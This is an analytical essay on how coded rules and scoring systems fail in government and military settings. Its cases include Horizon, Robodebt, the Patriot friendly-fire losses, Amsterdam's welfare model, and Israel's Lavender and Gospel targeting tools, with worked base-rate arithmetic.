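The Pentagon's inquiry could settle some of these questions, but the Pentagon has not published it. An officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted the findings to Central Command in April. A US official told Cohen that the delay since then was for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Other sources said that Central Command had restricted the interview material to a handful of officers, although it could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes avoid mistakes.

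No one had ordered the third stage of the standard damage assessment by early July either. In that stage, analysts go through all the intelligence on a strike. The official said the inquiry was meant to replace it. Assessment is the feedback step of the targeting cycle, and whichever explanation is right, the people selecting the next targets went months without its most detailed results.

In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to expect no publication before the 3 November elections. On 26 November O'Connor reported that the findings were still unreleased. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. It came closest in May, when Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American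 strike. Lotz's *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN mission concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The mission had asked American officials for information and received no response.

Central Command, working with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, has made dozens of changes to the Maven platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Analysts also receive more information from public sources, and they must do more to review and refresh planned targets before a commander authorises a strike.

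These changes are sensible, and they add the check that some staff wrongly thought they already had. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so a false entry will stay there until a person edits it, and another user may retrieve it without the warning. The new flags also help only if commanders heed them, and according to Cohen, commanders did not heed the old ones.

### The Horizon accounts

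Nobody at the Minab school could have known how a foreign database classified the building. In Britain's Post Office Horizon scandal, people saw false records on their own screens and reported them, but could not get them changed.

Sub-postmasters run local post office branches as self-employed contractors. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu's subsidiary ICL. Staff entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster counted less than that, the Post Office generally demanded that they pay the difference.

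Sometimes the missing money had never existed. In 2015, staff at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record the arrival of £8,000 in cash at an outlying branch. When the screen did not clear, someone pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts then showed £32,000 instead of £8,000, creating a false shortfall of £24,000.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a village Post Office branch in Hampshire, called the Post Office helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000. She followed the helpline's instructions, and the shortfall doubled. Over time the apparent losses reached about £36,000. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after prosecutors agreed to drop a charge of theft.

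A discrepancy calculated by Horizon meant that two numbers differed. The Post Office treated it as a loss for which the sub-postmaster was liable, and its investigators often treated the loss as a sign of dishonesty. The accounts alone could not support either conclusion.

From 2005, Horizon also gave sub-postmasters no way to set a disputed sum aside. At the end of an accounting period, they could only pay a shortfall or accept it as a debt to settle later, and the branch could not move on to the next period until it completed its accounts. In Agre's terms, the system's grammar of action did not include disagreement. Some people therefore confirmed figures they knew to be wrong so that they could keep trading, and prosecutors used those confirmations against them.

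As with Minab, better information existed elsewhere. Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors, but sub-postmasters could not see it. Fujitsu staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office denied this for years.

The law widened the gap. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought the requirement served no useful purpose, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. A reasonable argument for this presumption is that without it, a prosecutor might need an engineer in court for every breath test.

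A defendant had to point to a fault in a computer system before the prosecution had to prove that the system was reliable. This rule suits a breath-testing device better than a network of thousands of branches like Horizon, where Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults. Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records before her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

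Good overall performance also does not show that a particular shortfall was real. Suppose that Horizon handled six million transactions a day and recorded all but one in a million correctly (both figures are illustrative). It would still make six errors a day, and investigators would tend to encounter them because they looked at branches whose accounts did not balance. A court needed to know what share of such shortfalls came from the software, rather than the overall error rate, and the defence had little means of calculating that share.

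Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in the system had caused shortfalls on many occasions, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's and Misra's. Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in 2024 but left the presumption about computers in place. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began asking lawyers and technical experts how to change that presumption.

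## How rules written in code are applied

Before a program can apply a rule, somebody has to write the rule in a form the program can execute. Suppose a law gives a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. The program cannot check where a student actually lives, so a designer picks a variable that a database already holds, such as the student's registered address, and writes an instruction to pay the higher rate if it differs from the parents' address.

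The law does not cover students whose parents have separated and live at two addresses. An official could decide such a case when it arose, but the designer of a program has to decide in advance, and specifies that the student's address must differ from both. The designer also has to anticipate exceptions. A student who has fled a violent home may still be registered there, and will get the lower rate unless the program has a way to record the reason. The program then applies the same instruction to every student, including those in situations nobody foresaw.

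### From officials to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows this kind of translation in two areas of Dutch government. "Street-level bureaucrat" is the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals with citizens directly and has real freedom in deciding their cases. The officials who once awarded Dutch student grants were street-level bureaucrats. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

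Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Printing standard decisions required standard categories, which required standard questions on the form, so automating each step forced the agency to formalise the one before it. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then laid down the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the forms, and nobody judged an application unless the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. They saw it being replaced by a system-level bureaucracy, in which applicants enter the data themselves and the agency's core staff design and connect systems.

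Dutch speeding fines changed in a similar way. Until 1990 they came under criminal law. A police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. The fines then moved to administrative law, with a fixed amount for each excess speed. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign, and the collection agency had no way to consider one.

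The freedom to interpret the rules passed from officials to the designers, lawyers and IT staff who define the terms and link the databases. For example, the designers of the student-grant system built in their own reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading can affect everyone the rule covers, whereas an official's affects only the people whose cases that official handles.

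Still, software does make decisions more consistent. If a program never receives the fact that a student owns a car, the car can't affect the decision. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson in comparable agencies, which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily.

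A law is easy to code if it already has an if-then structure, but not if it lists interests for an official to weigh. Bovens and Zouridis confine their argument to large agencies that handle thousands of routine cases, and leave open whether it will also apply to teaching, nursing or policing. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later described agencies that use data science to plan their interventions, where a learned score may replace a written rule.

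### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a coded rule to annual income data, although the law based welfare benefits on earnings in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments, and the government launched it in 2015 as a budget measure. The program spread each person's annual income from tax office records evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

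Take an invented claimant who earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. While out of work she receives a benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. She has no earnings in those fortnights, so 500 dollars is the correct payment. The program has only her annual total of 26,000 dollars, and calculates as follows:

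- Assumed earnings per fortnight: 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 dollars
- Reduction in benefit: (1,000 − 200) × 0.50 = 400 dollars
- Benefit the program allows: 500 − 400 = 100 dollars
- Debt over 13 fortnights on benefit: 13 × 400 = 5,200 dollars

She owes nothing. Her tax record and the program's arithmetic are both correct, but the program calculates as if she earned the same amount every fortnight.

Averaging could also miss a real overpayment. Suppose another person is on the same benefit all year, earns 400 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and reports none of it. The benefit should have been reduced by 100 dollars in each of those fortnights, so this person was overpaid 1,300 dollars. But the program averages the earnings over the whole year, which gives 200 dollars a fortnight. A claimant may earn that much without losing any benefit, so the program finds no debt.

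In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, a professor who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, explained the flaw. Averaging in effect assumed stable earnings throughout the year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. It worked particularly badly for students because Australia's tax and academic years do not coincide. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

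The scheme's designers also had to decide what would happen when information was missing. The department asked people to confirm or correct their income, sometimes for years as far back as 2010–11. If they did not reply, or no longer had their payslips, the department could keep the averaged figure. Missing evidence therefore counted against the claimant, even though the department was asserting the debt.

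According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly 4,000 dollars each. Some of them may have received too much, but averaging alone could not establish who. The scheme drew heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone.

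Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected averaging in numerous cases while the scheme was running. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the program kept applying the same method to everyone else.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* repeats those words. The commission's witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Holmes had expected to learn how "such a patently unreliable methodology" entered a government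 programme. In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled to discover the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. She found it remarkable how little interest there had been in whether it was legal.

In November 2020 the government agreed to settle a class action by repaying 751 million dollars it had collected and paying 112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. After the Commission reported, the claimants' lawyers appealed the settlement and introduced new claims. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further 475 million. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* reports that the second deal needs the Federal Court's approval and could cost up to 548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs.

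### Aegis doctrine statements

Armed forces also turn written rules into code, sometimes because nobody will have time to consult the text. Rules of engagement, the orders that specify when forces may fire, often refer to a "hostile act" or "hostile intent". A radar can measure a detected object's track, meaning its recorded path, with its position, height, speed and direction, but it cannot measure intent.

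Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, links the ship's radar to its weapons. Its crew can enter pre-set engagement rules called doctrine statements. The crew enters doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions to threats, according to a Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*. An invented, much simplified example is: if a track is within 40 kilometres, below 300 metres, approaching faster than 2,000 km/h and not identified as friendly, then engage it.

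The last part of a statement may alert an operator, prepare an engagement and wait for approval, or let the system fire unless somebody stops it. Commanders can also switch statements on or off as the danger changes. The crew therefore keeps some discretion, whereas counter staff could not switch off Robodebt's averaging. But the crew can write conditions using only the variables that the system's engineers have made available.

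The argument for deciding in advance is strongest for missile defence, because a missile that appears 30 kilometres away and flies at 600 metres per second will arrive in 50 seconds. In a chapter of the book by Hepworth and colleagues, the philosopher Kate Devitt compares advance authorisation of weapons with the directives that patients write in case they become unable to make medical decisions. Commanders would study slowed-down simulations, consult experts and record which actions they permit before an attack, while they have time to think carefully. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems will behave predictably enough for this to work. A more basic problem is that a friendly aircraft can meet the criteria in a doctrine statement even when the system behaves predictably.

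Engineers also choose what the crew will see. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although Aegis supplied altitude data showing that it was climbing. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces part of the confusion to the display, which gave the altitude but not its rate of change. Operators in combat had to work that out themselves from readings taken at different times. An engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for a rate-of-change indicator. The official investigation put most of the blame on human error. The missing indicator made it easier to mistake a climbing aircraft for a descending one, though it does not excuse every decision that morning.

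### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A person must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. Hawley, who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley calls its rules "brittle" because they work badly in unusual or ambiguous cases.

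During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. On 23 March local time, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

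The classification rule used a track's flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answered an identification signal. The criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, so they were very broad, and the descending Tornado met them. Its "identification friend or foe" (IFF) transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit, so it did not reply to the battery's encrypted query. All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted mode that the battery could have tried, but it had not loaded the codes.

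The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

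British investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The other contributory factors they listed were the rules of engagement, the crew's training and isolation, the missing codes, the Tornado's transponder and the planning of air routes. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British account is more convincing because transponders sometimes fail, and a rule that treats the lack of a reply as evidence of an enemy needs other conditions strict enough to protect an aircraft whose transponder has failed.

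Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

According to Hawley, commanders had meanwhile kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired. On 2 April the software classified a false track as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but under the rule in force, the system would fire if the mode was automatic, the track was classified as a ballistic missile and a launcher was ready. His order met the last condition, and the system fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

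Central Command's published summary differs in places. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command found that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and that the centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors. The two versions are compatible if investigators counted the order to bring launchers to ready as an order to fire, which in practice it was. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference, and *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks". The second battery's report, which made everyone more confident, may therefore have come from the same interference.

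The accounts also differ on blame. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, while Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought the reprimand was undeserved because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents and found three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems shared too little information with one another. And Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack better than the actual war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. With 60 Patriot units watching that traffic, even a very rare error was likely to occur. The board recommended more operator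 control and changes to the software, displays and training.

Patriot's record against missiles was nonetheless good. The board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required that it specifically authorise every shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, and calls it lucky that no more came. He still supports a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot.

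### Testing and correcting a coded rule

A coded rule is written down, so people can read it and try it on test cases before it affects anyone. This is a considerable advantage over an official's unwritten habits. Testing income averaging on a single claimant who worked for half the year would have exposed its flaw. Engineers could likewise have tested Patriot's criteria on the case of a coalition aircraft flying its planned route home with its transponder switched off.

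Bovens and Zouridis proposed that parliaments review how agencies translate laws into software, and that agencies publish their decision trees and forms online. They also wanted hardship clauses, which let an official depart from the programmed result when it is plainly unjust. Publication lets one expert find a fault on behalf of everyone, including people who would not know to ask for help under a hardship clause. But publication would not have been enough to stop Robodebt. Whiteford had described the problem by 2017 and the tribunal had repeatedly ruled on it, but neither could make the department change the program.

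Armed forces keep their classification criteria secret from the enemy, so scrutiny has to come from testers and crews inside the system, who often get the chance late. *Machine Failing* describes the usual American procurement method as a "waterfall", in which officials set the requirements, a contractor writes the software, and its future operators give their views near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Some known faults are also repaired too late. In 1991, a Patriot computer at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had run for so long that an accumulated timing error let an Iraqi missile through, and 28 American soldiers died. Specialists had already written a correction but had not treated it as urgent, because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it.

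By 2017 the Army had added oversight to Patriot's engagement decisions and was teaching crews how to question a classification. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the script.

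## How scores and thresholds pick out people and targets

Engineers wrote Patriot's classification criteria, but a learned model derives its own from labelled examples, such as a tax office's old returns, each marked "honest" or "fraudulent". In training, the program first gives an arbitrary weight to each feature of a return, such as the size of the refund, and uses the weights to calculate a score for every old return. It compares the scores with the labels, adjusts the weights so that fraudulent returns score a little higher and honest ones a little lower, and repeats this many times. The office then tests the model on labelled returns that it kept out of training. If the model does well enough, the office can use it to score new returns.

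Suppose a new return scores 73 out of 100. It resembles the fraudulent examples more than most returns do, but this does not mean that 73% of returns with that score are fraudulent. The office could find out the actual share only by inspecting a batch of them. The score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold. If the threshold is 70, the return goes on the inspectors' list.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, on military decision-support software, describes how a learned model differs from a written rule. The model identifies an object as a missile by how closely the object matches those labelled "missile" in its training data. It can therefore handle cases that nobody could define in advance, but users find it harder to understand or predict. It also needs training examples that resemble the cases it will later be used on, and an enemy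 who changes behaviour can quickly make those examples obsolete.

### How much of the list is correct

Three quantities determine how far anyone can trust such a list. The base rate, p, is the share of the population that belongs to the group sought. The detection rate, s, is the share of that group that the system flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of everyone else that it flags wrongly. In a population of N people, the system flags N × p × s members of the group and N × (1 − p) × f other people. N cancels out, which leaves:

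Share of flagged cases that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In an invented example, 10,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 belong to the group, so p is 1%. At a strict threshold, the system detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A lower threshold raises the detection rate to 95% and the false-positive rate to 3%.

| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
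| **Correct names** | 9,000 | 9,500 | +500 |
| **Wrong names** | 9,900 | 29,700 | +19,800 |
| **Members missed** | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |
| **Share of the list that is correct** | 48% | 24% | −24 points |

Even at the strict threshold, more than half the flagged names are wrong, because the group being sought is so small that 90% of it is fewer people than 1% of everyone else. The system still classifies 98.9% of the population correctly, but a system that flagged nobody would classify 99% correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide when the group being sought is rare.

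The base rate matters as much as the software. If investigators first narrowed the population to 20,000 people, half of them members, the same system at the strict threshold would correctly flag 9,000 people and wrongly flag 100. A tool that works well on people already under suspicion can therefore do badly when an agency applies it to everyone.

Lowering the threshold finds 500 more members and wrongly flags 19,800 more people, or about 40 for each additional member. This is worthwhile only if missing one member is at least 40 times as bad as wrongly flagging one person. Statisticians can calculate the ratio, but whether it is acceptable depends on what happens to the people on the list. That judgment is a policy decision, even when a technician makes it by changing a setting. Staff numbers often influence it too. An office that can investigate only 20,000 people has a practical reason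 to prefer the strict threshold, which flags 18,900 people, to the lower one, which flags 39,200.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the model, called Smart Check, used 15 data points, including applicants' housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, to label each application as worth investigating or not. An enforcement officer then checked whether each flagged application needed an investigation, a second officer investigated those that did, and an employee in another department made the decision. The city expected the model to find unlawful claims better than its staff did, with fewer needless investigations and more equal treatment of applicants of different ages and nationalities.

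Amsterdam prepared unusually carefully. It gave Lighthouse Reports, which published *The Limits of Ethical AI*, access to the system and let it run tests on the real data through city officials. The city had chosen an explainable model and spent hundreds of thousands of euros on the project. When early tests showed ethnic bias, the developers reweighted the training data, changing how much influence different examples had. The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the plan. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, objected to the very idea of scoring every applicant. Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025) report in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* that he nearly fell off his chair when he heard of it.

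The pilot on real applications ran from April to July 2023. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model did no better than the caseworkers. The number of investigations mostly rose, although the city had wanted fewer. The city shelved the project in autumn 2024. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still gives the expected advantages and not the pilot's results.

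The labels were part of the difficulty. The model learned from past applications that had needed further investigation, and nobody knew how many unlawful claims had passed without investigation. During the pilot, staff could discover that a flagged applicant was entitled to benefits, but they had little chance of discovering an ineligible applicant whom the model had not flagged. The city could therefore estimate what share of the flagged applicants were ineligible, but not what share of all ineligible applicants the model had flagged.

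"Fair" also has several meanings, which can conflict. Suppose that 10% of applicants in one group are ineligible and 5% in another, and that in both groups the model detects 60% of ineligible applicants and wrongly flags 10% of eligible ones (all invented figures). Eligible people in both groups then face the same risk of a needless investigation. But 40% of the flags are correct in the first group and only 24% in the second, so a flag is weaker evidence against someone in the second group. Equalising those shares would mean giving the groups different detection or false-positive rates, and better engineering cannot settle which kind of equality a city should want.

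Amsterdam's model failed even though earlier tests had looked promising. This is a good reason to run a pilot, but it does not show that every such model will fail. The harm from an error was also limited, because a wrongly flagged applicant faced an unpleasant investigation by people who could still drop the case.

### Lavender

Israel's military has used scoring software in Gaza. The fullest account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever their rank. In earlier wars it had allowed this only for senior commanders. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, so the army used a program called Lavender to find them.

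These officers said Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about Lavender, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak lists inputs such as phone locations, communications, payments, surveillance footage and family relationships. He says the program uses positive-unlabelled learning, which means that its only labelled examples are known militants and it searches the unlabelled population for people who resemble them.

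Human Rights Watch (2024) found the same method in a 2023 presentation by a senior officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The organisation believes the officer was describing either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. It also cites a book by the unit's then commander, Yossi Sariel, whose examples of suspicious features include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Many civilians change phones and addresses repeatedly in a war, because they flee their homes and lose or share their phones.

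The labels were disputed too. A source who had worked with the data science team told +972 Magazine that the training examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

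The list had about 37,000 names at its peak, but its length depended on the threshold. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that superiors constantly demanded more targets and that on days without enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He spent about 20 seconds on each name to confirm that it belonged to a man.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and denies that it is a list of people approved for attack (IDF 2024, last updated 19 October 2026). Its rules require an analyst to identify each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer to approve the identification, and a commander to decide on the strike. An earlier statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, went further, denying that the military uses any AI system to predict whether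 a person is a terrorist.

That last denial is hard to reconcile with the military's own publicity. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes the head of Unit 8200's AI centre on "a system that knows how to locate dangerous people" based on a list of people already incriminated. This may be a different program from the database called Lavender, but there is strong evidence that the military had scoring software of this kind.

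It is less certain how officers used Lavender. The military mostly describes what its rules require, and the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war, so both accounts could be partly right. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that a later documentary, *NAZA*, draws on testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel. But Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender investigation, co-directed the film, so it is not independent confirmation.

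### What "90 percent accuracy" means

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers accept the program's selections without examining the intelligence behind them.

This figure, given by the formula above, is the share of flagged cases that are correct. If it held for the whole list of 37,000, about 33,300 people would be correctly flagged and 3,700 wrongly flagged. The figure does not show how many militants Lavender missed.

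The 10% error figure refers to the people Lavender flagged, not to all of Gaza's civilians. If Gaza had 40,000 militants (an assumption for illustration), about 2.26 million residents were not militants. Wrongly listing 3,700 of them would be a false-positive rate of only about 0.16%, while a rate of 10% would have put 226,000 of them on the list. Taken at face value, the figure describes a fairly selective system. There are better reasons to doubt the figure than the sample size, since even 300 cases would give a margin of error of only three or four percentage points.

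The 90% result counts people "affiliated with Hamas", which can include people outside its military wing, such as a ministry employee. The staff who checked the sample may also have relied on some of the same intelligence as the program, in which case they would have missed any errors in it. The result applies only to the threshold in use at the time. Lowering the threshold usually adds a larger proportion of wrong names, as in the invented example, so the 90% figure does not show how accurate the longer lists would be. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

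The figure is also a count of names, not deaths. Even if a name is correct, someone else may be carrying the phone linked to it. Two of the officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, whereas the IDF says it assesses the expected harm of every strike individually. If the officers are right, most of the dead could be civilians even if every name on the list were correct.

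B. defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This argument is serious because grieving or exhausted people also make mistakes. Assessing it requires the error rate of the older, slower process on the same kind of target, but no such figure seems to be public.

The military has also not published the features, the thresholds or the method of the sample check. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two sides' accounts, notes that Unit 8200 reportedly loosened the search parameters in the first weeks, but that outsiders do not know what those parameters were. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used its digital tools, so it is unclear how many of the 37,000 people were attacked.

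### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other physical objects as targets. The IDF says it first used the system operationally in 2021, and that an analyst must examine each suggestion before an authorised officer approves it. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably also uses positive-unlabeled learning, but Rehak points out that much less is known about it than about Lavender. No error rate for the Gospel appears to be public.

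An error rate for the Gospel would be hard to interpret because it would depend on what people had decided to count as a target. Drawing on media reports, Human Rights Watch lists four kinds of target that the Gospel identifies: military sites, underground sites such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Intelligence analysts described power targets as civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. A program could identify an apartment tower correctly and still list it for attack because someone had decided that such towers were targets.

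The Gospel is part of a larger organisation. In earlier conflicts, the Israeli air force ran out of known targets within a few weeks. According to RUSI, the government responded in 2019 by announcing a targeting directorate, with hundreds of soldiers and analysts, to build a "bank" of targets before a war. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that the Gospel could quickly add hundreds more targets and that senior officers disagreed about the quality of the intelligence.

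The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that accuracy is different from restraint, because a more precise system creates the conditions for many more attacks. An army that halves its error rate but strikes three times as many targets makes 50% more mistakes. It is hard to say how much of the bombing the software caused. Nobody has published how many of the 15,000 targets came from the Gospel, and Ben Daniel cites a report that Prime Minister Netanyahu demanded heavier bombing two days into the war, whether or not the army had approved targets.

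### Recognising objects in images

Models that recognise vehicles or launchers in images also work with scores. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, comparing the American Maven platform with human analysts. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%.

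These figures are more than two years old, and Maven has changed since, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published newer ones. Livingstone gives no human figure for bad weather, so the gap in those conditions could be larger or smaller. A single percentage also combines the error of overlooking a missile launcher, which leaves a threat in place, with that of mistaking a water truck for a launcher, which may get the driver killed.

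A model's stated confidence needs to be tested against how often the model is right. In an example from the ICRC, a system identifies a vehicle as an enemy tank with "85% confidence" and recommends artillery. That figure is useful only if about 85 in 100 such predictions are right, a property called calibration. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but gave its confidence as 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

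Opponents also hide targets from the model. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives against targets in the open, so a test on uncovered vehicles would be a poor guide to its performance on most of the Ukrainian front.

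## How software directs, rates and rewards workers and soldiers

A score can influence how a person acts if they know about it and need what it brings. Algorithmic management, in which software assigns, monitors, rates, pays or removes workers, relies heavily on this effect. Ukraine's armed forces similarly give drone units points for the targets they hit, which the units can spend on equipment.

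### One evening's driving

Tariq, an invented driver who works through a ride-hailing app, logs in at six on a Friday. Nobody has told him when to start or where to go, but a map on his phone highlights the busy districts, so he drives to one and waits, unpaid. After 20 minutes the app offers him £9 for a trip of about 25 minutes, and he has a few seconds to accept.

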